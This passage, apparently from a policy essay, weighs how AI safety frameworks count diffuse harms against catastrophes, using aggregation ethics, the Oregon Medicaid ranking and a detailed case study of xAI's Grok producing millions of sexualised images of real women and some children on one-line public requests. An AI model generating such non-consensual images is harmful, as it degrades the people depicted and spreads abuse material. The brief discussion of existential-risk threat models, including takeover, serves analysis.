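Comparing claims only with those on the opposing side avoids this result but produces another. Suppose ten people with severe impairments narrowly outweigh one dying person. One mild impairment is then added to the dying person's side, and a billion mild impairments to the other. The billion don't count because they are compared with a death, but the one does because it is compared with severe impairments, so it could change the decision in the dying person's favour. Mann's *The relevance view* defends this second reading against Tomlin's criticisms.

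Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raises a related objection, which Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* restates with hospital wards. In one decision, five people who will each lose a limb outweigh one person who will die. In another, 1,000 people who will each lose a finger outweigh 100 who face paraplegia. Now suppose the hospital merges the two losing wards into one and the two winning wards into another, and has to choose between them. If the winners still win, the view has a worse problem. Given a choice between only the dying person and the 1,000 people who will each lose a finger, the hospital would save the dying person. But adding 100 people facing paraplegia to that person's side, and only five facing the loss of a limb to the other, would make the hospital abandon that person. If the losers now win, the result depends on how the hospital groups its patients.

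Hart accepts that grouping can matter. A football team can be weaker than its opponents in every position and still win because its players work well together. Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest one on the other side. In the merged wards, the paraplegia claims then cancel the lost-limb claims, nothing that remains can outweigh the death, and the lost fingers are disregarded. This reply shows that the view can be consistent, but it leaves a problem for anyone who audits decisions. A developer could get a different answer by assessing two models together rather than separately, even if the same people are hurt either way.

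Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also develops a version for more complicated cases, so the dispute over mixed groups isn't settled.

Tomlin's point about budgets may matter more in practice. A hospital trust might have $1 million, two patients who each need a $500,000 operation to survive, and a billion people who each need a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. The trust can't treat everyone, but it could pay for any two of these people. Voorhoeve's principle applies only when two people's claims cannot both be met, so it gives no answer here. A developer's safety budget is usually similar. The company can pay for both image filters and tests of biological capabilities, and must decide how much to spend on each. The middle view fits better when one decision, such as whether to release a model, settles all the claims at once.

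### Judging before or after the outcome is known

The comparisons so far have assumed that the deaths are certain. If a disaster has a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing a million people, and that risk is spread evenly over about 8 billion people, each person has a 1.25 in a million chance of dying from it each year. If each death would take away 40 years of healthy life, each person's expected loss is 0.00005 DALYs a year, or about 26 minutes of healthy life.

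A child in the countries UNICEF Innocenti surveyed has about a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming a victim of synthetic sexual abuse. At 0.1 DALYs per case, the child's expected loss is about 17 hours of healthy life, or 40 times one person's expected loss from the disaster. The disaster still has the larger total because everyone in the world bears that risk. Comparing individuals' prospects would therefore give priority to protecting the child, even though adding up the losses would give priority to preventing the disaster.

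Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's prospects in advance (the ex ante view) or the losses they will end up with (the ex post view). If the middle view uses prospects, each person's expected loss from the disaster is 26 minutes, which is trivial beside case C, so 8 billion such risks would not count against one person who is certain to have the lasting illness. Tomlin notes that Michael Otsuka has used Kamm's principle in this way to avoid adding many people's small risks of death when one person is certain to suffer serious harm. But if the risks are independent, a 1.25 in a million risk to each of 8 billion people means that about 10,000 of them will die. It is hard to believe that their deaths matter less because nobody can name them in advance.

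Judging by outcomes does count those deaths, but it has its own problem. Suppose a million users will each suffer case B unless the developer makes a change that gives each of them a one in a million risk of death. The change spares each user 0.067 DALYs and adds an expected 0.00004, but about one of them will die. Someone who judges by outcomes and thinks that case B never counts against a death must refuse the change, even though every user has good reason to want it.

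Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, argues that people who hold the middle view have to discount a possible death by its probability, since it would be absurd to treat the tiny chance of killing someone on a drive to the shops as a certainty. But if enough people drive to the shops for popcorn, someone will be killed for the sake of that trivial benefit. Lazar considers five ways of extending the view to risk and thinks the last is promising. Horton argues that the middle view gives unacceptable results in cases involving risk and repeated decisions. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflicts arise without risk, because they come from principles about how a series of choices should fit together, and Wu thinks those principles are mistaken.

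Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to argue that all harms, however small, should be added together. He argues that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one in a million risk of death, which would kill about five of them. He also argues that this risk is better than a day-long headache for each of them, since people accept such a risk when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. If both judgements are right, five million headaches are worse than one death. A supporter of the middle view can reply that a person may take a risk to cure their own headache, but that no one else may choose a stranger's death to cure five million headaches.

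Adding up harms is fairly easy to defend when a policy covers millions of people and nobody can predict which of them will be harmed, because it usually matches what each of them would choose. The objection to adding is strongest when the developer knows who will bear the worst harm, as might happen if a change would endanger a few users already in crisis but please everyone else.

### Oregon's ranking of treatments

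In 1990, an Oregon state commission was deciding which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It published a draft list of more than 1,600 treatments, ranked by cost per unit of health gained. Capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the woman if untreated.

David Hadorn, a physician, published the figures behind the two entries in 1991. A capped tooth brought a small improvement for four years, worth about 0.3 years of full health, for about $38. The surgery brought about 34 years for about $4,000. Both cost around $120 per healthy year. For the price of one operation, the state could cap about 105 teeth, which by its own calculations would bring nearly the same benefit.

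The public reaction was scathing, and the commission abandoned the method. Its next list began with broad categories and put treatments that prevent death from acute conditions near the top. Crude estimates of costs and benefits explain some of the strange rankings in the draft, but even with better data, the method would still have treated capping enough teeth as equal in value to saving a life.

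An AI developer that ranked its safeguards this way could get similar results. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and prevents 20,000 cases of abuse at 0.1 DALYs each, or $500 per DALY. A security measure costs $100 million and cuts the yearly chance of a million deaths from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If each death counts as 40 DALYs, the security measure costs $2,500 per DALY, so the filter ranks first. The ranking does no damage if the company pays for both. But if the company runs out of money after paying for the filter and a hundred other cheap measures, it will not have reduced the larger danger.

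### Numbers that are too large to feel

Another possible explanation for the reaction in Oregon is that people compared one tooth with one life and never really pictured 105 teeth. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that people's concern rises far less than the number of victims does. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

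Norcross makes a similar observation about charity. People donate a lot of money to help one child on television who needs an operation. A disaster that threatens thousands of children may raise less, and will almost certainly not raise thousands of times as much, even though nobody thinks that each of those children matters less than the one on television.

People who can't feel the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000 may not be good judges of a billion headaches. This weakens the evidence for the middle view, which depends heavily on the intuition that no number of headaches could outweigh a death. Judgements about disasters have the same problem, since a billion deaths may not feel a thousand times as bad as a million. The problem therefore gives no general reason to prioritise either diffuse harms or catastrophes.

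An assessor can reduce the problem by scaling down the numbers before asking anyone to judge them. At 0.1 DALYs per case, 20,000 cases to 50 deaths is the same ratio as 400 cases to one death. Comparing 4 million cases with a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths gives the same ratio, if an expected death counts the same as a certain one. Four hundred people would fit in a school hall, and the assessor can describe how many recover within months, how many are still ill after five years and how many never find out they were harmed.

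## Do catastrophic-risk thresholds underweight diffuse harms?

Critics of frontier safety frameworks argue that a harm can be very large in total without requiring a developer to delay a model. The frameworks measure severe harm in deaths, injuries and money, and some count only the harm caused by a single incident. Critics can object to this without believing that a fake sexual image is anywhere near as bad as a death. They need only argue that the victims' combined losses would matter if an explosion had caused them, and that nothing in the framework obliges the developer to act on them.

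The best test so far came around the start of 2026, when the social network X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised pictures of real people on an unprecedented scale.

### What Grok allowed

xAI, the company that made Grok, also owned the social network X. In August 2025 it gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot, and late that year X added Grok's image editor to the network. Anyone could ask Grok's public account on X, in a few words, to undress a person in a photograph someone else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly.

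*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Some of the women pictured were celebrities and others seemed to be ordinary users. One replied to a picture of herself, "I didn’t give you my permission". The news site Indicator reports that Grok also put a bikini on the corpse of a woman who had just been killed in Minneapolis. Because she was already dead, the image could not affect her health, so a health measure would record at most her relatives' distress.

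### How researchers estimated the number of images

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to identify which of those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000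 and 28,000.

*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, examined a third sample, of more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of them. The detection company Copyleaks reported about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, far below the nearly 140 a minute implied by the estimate of 1.8 million. But Copyleaks called its figure conservative, watched only part of the stream and looked at the first day of the surge.

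| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of the sample |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | About one a minute |

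The two large estimates include images whether or not the person shown agreed to them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would probably include Musk's picture of himself. Both estimates count images, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people those images showed.

### How the company, regulators and courts responded

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to people who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said that Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. X and xAI also promised to block such images where they are illegal, according to a Futurism timeline. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.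 The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

After that, Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said the people shown had not consented, according to a Reuters investigation cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit generated material was still available.

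The company has mostly treated the abuse as misconduct by users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November it said that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). That may describe some of the later cases, but in early January a one-line public request was enough.

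Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It has not made a finding yet. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission's investigation is also still open.

In the United States, women have sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a California federal judge let them remain anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. xAI also failed to have a proposed class action paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, and failed to block a Minnesota law banning AI nudify apps, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's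 xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*.

Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November under existing consumer protection law, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Both states allege that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon also alleges that releasing the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The courts have not yet decided either case.

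A consumer protection claim oddly describes a dignitary harm as the deception of customers. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, presents the case as justice for the millions of Virginians who have X accounts and were misled. A woman without an account whose colleague uploaded her photograph has suffered the same dignitary harm, but she was never a misled customer.

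### Applying OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's criteria are useful here because they set out the industry's reasons for a narrow scope more precisely than most. They did not bind xAI, but they can be applied to what its product did.

*Plausible.* The abuse happened, so the causal path is not in doubt.

The abuse is *measurable*, since Reuters tested for it simply by asking Grok for such images. The result doesn't show how many people will become ill, but tests for biological weapons have the same limitation, since they measure knowledge rather than deaths.

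Fake nudes existed in 2021, OpenAI's baseline, so whether Grok's harm is "net new" depends on how far it increased their scale or made them easier to produce. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. In nine days, Grok made about 40 times as many images as the forum had videos. This overstates the difference, because a pornographic video takes more work than a picture of someone in a bikini and probably does more damage. Even so, it is hard to argue that Grok neither increased the scale of fake nudes nor made them easier to produce.

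*Instantaneous or irremediable.* On 15 January, a week after X's first restrictions, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that people could still open images from deleted posts through their direct URLs. X could have fixed both problems, so they are evidence of poor moderation as much as of irremediable harm. But X could not recall the copies people had saved.

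*Severe.* To compare the Grok episode with OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, an assessor has to turn images into victims:

victims = images × share that show real people without consent ÷ images per victim

Suppose that half of the 1.8 million images showed real women who had not agreed to them. Mr. Deepfakes had about 11 videos per person, and at that ratio Grok's images would have had about 80,000 victims. If one victim in 20 developed the lasting depression in case C, as in the hypothetical group in the section on dignity, that would be 4,000 people and about 8,000 DALYs. This equals the health loss from 200 deaths that each take 40 years of life.

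Every step in this estimate is a guess. If each victim appeared in 100 images, there would be only 9,000 victims, and the loss would equal about 23 deaths. If the average victim had mild anxiety for six months, the loss to 80,000 victims would equal 30 deaths. Many of the pictures showed people in swimwear rather than nude, which may have made the average reaction milder. The table uses the middle estimate to separate the effect of the harm's size from the effect of the wording, and it uses 2,000 for "thousands".

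| Wording of the threshold | What the estimate gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths, with illness converted into deaths | 200 | Fails |
| Grave injury to thousands, bodily injury only | None known | Fails |
| Grave injury to thousands, including lasting mental illness | 4,000 people | Passes |
| More than 50 deaths, with illness converted and all victims added | 200 | Passes |
| More than 50 deaths from a single incident, with each victim a separate incident | 0.05 | Fails |

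The failure in the first row is due to the size of the harm, since someone with five years of depression has lost far less than someone who has died, and 200 is a tenth of 2,000. The failures in the second and last rows are due to the wording, since a drafter could reverse them just by defining "grave injury" or dropping the single-incident rule. The wording is also why the dignitary harm to the other 76,000 people does not appear in any row, since none of these thresholds covers it.

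California's law would exclude the episode even without its single-incident rule, because Grok followed its users' requests and did none of the things the statute lists.

### Whether a wider framework would have stopped it

xAI had a framework when it released the image editor, but its threshold concerned only large attacks with weapons of mass destruction or through cyberterrorism. xAI could therefore have followed its framework exactly and released Grok as it was.

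Other rules already covered these images, so a wider framework would not necessarily have prevented the abuse. Since March 2025, UK law has required platforms such as X to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual reports under that law and found that X had not assessed Grok in any of them. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

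X also had the technical means to limit these images. It cut their number in a single day by restricting who could make them, and about a week later it announced a block on editing images of real people. It could have taken both steps before the launch. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which Vergnolle contrasts with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle thinks Grok's guardrails were removed or never built for speed, edginess and market value, and that Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding more.

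A company with those priorities could easily have covered sexual images in its framework and released the editor anyway. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 risk-management criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say.

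The existing rules have gaps. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it, but the Commission has not yet ruled on that. Ofcom's case is about X, so it does not cover what people made in private on Grok's own app. According to the law firm Katten, the UK law does not apply to chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. That exemption probably doesn't apply to Grok, but it could apply to a companion chatbot that makes its users ill, so existing law may protect people less well from that harm than from sexual images.

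Enforcement was also slow. Grok made 1.8 million images in nine days, and eleven months later neither regulator had reached a finding. A large fine might deter other companies, but only a check before release could have protected these victims.

The episode therefore looks mainly like a failure to apply existing rules, and a broader voluntary framework at xAI would probably have changed little. A framework's scope matters more at a company that treats the framework as binding. OpenAI, for example, paused some training partly because of its cybersecurity threshold, but it has made no comparable commitment for sexual images.

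### Leaving other harms to product policy and criminal law

Companies can fairly reply that frontier frameworks were never meant to cover every risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says that many developers have broader policies for other risks and that frameworks add a layer of scrutiny for the most extreme ones. This division is sensible because a developer cannot recall instructions for a biological weapon once they are out, whereas it can repair a weak image filter within days of seeing it fail. Police and courts can also punish someone who makes a sexual image, but the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who plans to die in an attack.

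The reply holds only if the other layer exists. At xAI, that layer apparently consisted of a few people, and X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk in its own reports. Criminal law deals with makers one at a time, which works poorly when there are hundreds of thousands of images a day and many makers are anonymous. The reply's strength therefore depends on the company. OpenAI has usage rules, filters and tests for mental health, but none has a stated threshold for delaying a release.

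### The claim that other tools would do the same damage

If people could have made the same images elsewhere, restricting one model would spare few victims. The Forum's first condition for including a risk in a framework is that the model must add danger, not merely replace a tool that works about as well. *Sexualized images on X*, written by Marsh for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives this reasoning some support. It says non-consensual AI images on X go "much further than Grok", and quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

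The Grok figures are evidence against the strong version of the claim. Other tools were available throughout December, yet Grok's output rose 14-fold after one famous user drew attention to the feature. Many of those who joined in had probably never looked for a nudifying app. Nobody knows how many moved to other tools once X restricted it. If only a fifth of the abuse was additional, the middle estimate falls from 200 deaths to 40, which is below a threshold of 50 but still a serious harm.

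Measuring risk against existing tools has another flaw, which the Forum acknowledges and calls "risk creep". Each company can say its model adds little to what competitors already offer, so the whole industry can become more dangerous without any release counting as a large step. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that measure their risks relative to competitors. OpenAI's criterion avoids much of this problem by using 2021 as a fixed baseline.

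### The expected size of rare disasters

Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously can accept everything so far and still think that frameworks have their priorities right. By the earlier break-even calculation, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 400,000 DALYs. The middle estimate for the Grok episode is 8,000 DALYs, the same as the expected loss from a one in 5,000 chance of that disaster. A company with only enough money to reduce one of these risks should usually work on preventing the disaster, unless it can do very little to make the disaster less likely.

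But deciding whether to release a product rarely means choosing between preventing diffuse harms and preventing catastrophes. X could have switched off an image editor without giving up any work on biological-weapons risks. The harm should be weighed against the cost of waiting. At £70,000 per year of healthy life, 8,000 DALYs are worth £560 million, and the lower estimate based on mild anxiety gives £84 million. Waiting a few weeks to add the mid-January restrictions would have been worthwhile unless it cost more than that, even if they had prevented only part of the abuse. The size of rare disasters is a good reason to spend more on preventing them, but it doesn't justify releasing a harmful product when the safeguard is cheap.

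### Whether accumulated harms can become catastrophic

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the separation between diffuse harms and catastrophes in the argument about rare disasters. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse in what humanity can achieve. It is usually pictured as a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking over, a view Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord explicitly excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

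Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis. Less severe harms, such as false information, loss of privacy, biased decisions and economic disruption, interact over a long period and weaken the institutions that help societies recover from shocks. A shock that a society with stronger institutions would have survived then causes a collapse. Climate change is similar in that each emission seems minor, but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

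Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve attention, and deliberately concentrates on how things might go wrong.

If either of them is right, a single-incident rule could lead investigators to the wrong cause. They would ask whether a model had contributed to the final shock, although the important contributions had come years earlier and were each too small to count. Even someone who cares only about catastrophes therefore has a reason to track totals. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories, so few would be likely to notice such a build-up.

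The argument is weaker for synthetic sexual abuse than for disinformation. Disinformation could plausibly weaken a democracy before a crisis. Synthetic sexual images might do so by causing women to withdraw from politics and journalism to avoid being targeted, or by making people stop trusting photographs, but nobody has shown that either effect is large enough to threaten a society's ability to recover. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her still has a valid complaint, even if such images pose no risk to society.

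### Competition for attention

The last reply is that a longer list of severe harms would spread a developer's attention too thinly. Safety staff are scarce, and a threshold that every image model crosses would soon become a formality. The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave companies offer some support for this, since most companies have not yet handled the shorter list well. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept.

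Critics of catastrophic-risk research fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

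This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry and concern about one danger leaves less for others. It also gives some reason to doubt the companies' version, because concern about one kind of harm does not seem to make people indifferent to the other. But the experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read some headlines, not how a company divides a limited budget. A safety team of three has to choose which tests to run each week, even if its members worry about both pandemics and deepfakes.

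Some harms also take more effort to test for than others. Testing whether a model will undress someone in a photograph takes an afternoon and no knowledge of biology, so the people who test for weapons don't need to do it. Detecting whether months of conversation make some users ill is far harder, so the companies' objection is stronger there.

### Weight, adding and triggers

The charge that thresholds underweight diffuse harms is weakest when applied to the weight of a single case. The published disability weights for serious mental illness are probably accurate to within a factor of about two, and doubling them would raise the middle estimate for Grok from 200 deaths to 400, still far below OpenAI's "thousands". Dignitary harm, however, has no weight in any threshold, and assigning it one would not be enough unless the rules on adding harms and on triggers also changed.

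California's law and OpenAI's governance framework test each incident separately, so the charge that thresholds fail to add up diffuse harms is right about them. It is less clear-cut for the Preparedness Framework, where the outcome depends on whether "grave injury" includes lasting depression. Moral doubts about adding up small harms matter less here than they first seem to, because case C accounts for 85 per cent of the lost health in the invented group of 10,000 victims. Someone who counts lasting illness but refuses to weigh any number of passing anxieties against a death therefore reaches nearly the same total.

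The charge is strongest when applied to the triggers that require a developer to hold back a release. The EU code leaves the developer to decide whether fake sexual images are a systemic risk. Under the other frameworks and laws covered here, no number of these images obliges a developer to wait. The companies' replies justify giving this harm a lower priority than a pandemic, and perhaps a separate policy with different staff, but they don't justify having no point at which someone must stop a release, especially when the test is quick, the safeguard is cheap and the pictures cannot be recalled.

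## Setting thresholds and duties for diffuse harms

A framework with a stopping point for diffuse harms needs to define what triggers it. Rule-makers can ban tools that lack adequate safeguards, limit the total harm a service causes in a year, require a test before each new product feature, or require companies to monitor and report harm after release. Recent laws use versions of all of these except the yearly limit.

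### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most frontier frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts these with risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given level of harm. For example, a company might promise that its system will not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack costing a given amount.

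Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, partly because a company that states its limit in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting a higher risk later. But they doubt that anyone can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and they worry that a limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

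Their main reason for caution is weaker for diffuse harms. Nobody has data on pandemics caused with the help of AI, but a harm that happens a thousand times a month can be counted, at least roughly. Capability thresholds are also less informative here. Most image models could produce a convincing nude without safeguards, so the number of victims depends mainly on the safeguards, the users and the product's design. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a severity scale can be based on harmful events, such as the creation of a deepfake. A limit based on such events would count case A, in which the victim never finds out, without requiring evidence of illness.

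More recent work leaves the choice of harms open. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage determines which impacts get attention and how much risk is acceptable. They draw mainly on the ISO/IEC safety guide because they see protecting life and physical integrity as the primary objective for frontier AI, although the guide no longer limits harm to physical injury.

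### A ban with required safeguards

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

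A provider breaks the rules by marketing a system for this purpose. A provider of a general image tool also breaks them if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

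The advantage of a ban is that nobody has to weigh or add up the harm. The recitals cite human dignity, personal autonomy and lasting psychological harm as reasons for the ban, but a regulator does not have to prove that any victim became ill or even knew about the image. Companies can still develop the underlying image technology, because the ban applies only when they put a system on the market or into service.

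A ban can fail through its definition. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in swimwear or underwear, so a tool limited to such pictures could probably stay on the market. The AI Act's rules for users also exclude personal, non-professional activity. The ban therefore does not cover a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph for private amusement, and that case is left to national criminal law.

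Enforcement is the other weakness. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest sites were still online the day the ban took effect. The ten leading sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). When auditors uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site, eight of the ten removed items of clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The only safeguard was a box where users confirmed they had consent.

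The test used a synthetic woman, so it wronged nobody. The resulting pictures did not show an identifiable person and so were not themselves prohibited images, but a site that relies on a tick box cannot tell whether a picture shows a real person. One day is too short a time to judge a law, although some governments were plainly not ready. In *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), an APA-OTS press release, the Austrian Greens complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban.

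The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small app with a turnover of €2 million can therefore be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter an owner who expects never to be caught. Pressure on the companies that lead users to these apps could be more effective. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to limit access (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

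### A cumulative threshold

A cumulative threshold replaces the single incident with everything a service causes over a period:

cases per year = users × monthly rate × 12

A service with 100 million users that harms 1 in 100,000 of them each month causes 1,000 cases a month, or 12,000 a year. A single-incident rule like the one in California's SB 53 would cover none of them, because each incident has one victim.

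Suppose instead that a company must restrict the feature responsible once the estimated health loss over any 12 months reaches 2,000 DALYs, the amount treated earlier as equivalent to 50 deaths. When this happens depends on the average loss per case.

| Average loss per case | Loss per month | Loss per year | When the company must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 DALYs | 100 | 1,200 | Never |
| 0.39 DALYs (average for victims who know, in the invented group) | 390 | 4,680 | Sixth month |
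| 1.98 DALYs (case C, lasting depression) | 1,980 | 23,760 | Second month |

This threshold revives the disputes about disability weights and gives dignitary harm a value of zero. A limit on the number of cases is simpler and can include case A. If the limit is 5,000 cases in any 12 months, the service reaches it at the end of the fifth month. The drafter still sets an exchange rate between types of harm by choosing a limit for each, but everybody can see and challenge that rate.

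Underreporting can easily defeat such a limit. If one victim in ten complains to the company, it records 1,200 cases a year and never has to act. At the rate of under 1 per cent that UNICEF Innocenti found for reports to authorities and helplines, it would record fewer than 120. The rule should therefore use an estimate:

estimated cases = recorded cases ÷ share of cases that victims report

A survey can measure the share. Without this correction, a company could stay below the limit by making its complaint form hard to find.

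A narrow definition has a similar effect. If the rule counts only victims diagnosed with lasting depression, and one in 20 develops it, the 12,000 cases become 600. If only a tenth of those are reported, the company records 60.

Published counts already vary widely with the definition used. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of them appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Others had, for example, their portrait and biography on a page that linked to an undressing tool. Both counts are useful, but a limit of 20 would be exceeded under the first definition and not the second, so the rule has to specify the definition before counting begins.

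The rule should also apply to total cases across the whole service. If the count restarted with each new model version, a company that released one every four months would record 4,000 cases per version and never reach the 5,000 threshold.

A fair objection to a cumulative limit is that it penalises size. If the service doubles its users at the same rate, it causes 24,000 cases, even though nobody is at greater risk and the benefits have presumably doubled too. An app with 100,000 users and a monthly rate of 1 in 1,000 causes only 1,200 cases a year and stays under the limit, although its rate is 100 times as high. It is better to limit both the total and the rate.

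The nuclear limits give a rough sense of scale for that rate. A monthly rate of 1 in 100,000 is 1.2 in 10,000 a year, slightly above the level at which the risk of death from a nuclear plant becomes unacceptable. But Case C is much less bad than death. If it counts as a twentieth of a death, the rate is equivalent to 6 deaths per million users a year. That is between the two nuclear limits, where British regulators expect operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The comparison works best for chatbots, because the victims of an image generator are often people who have never used it.

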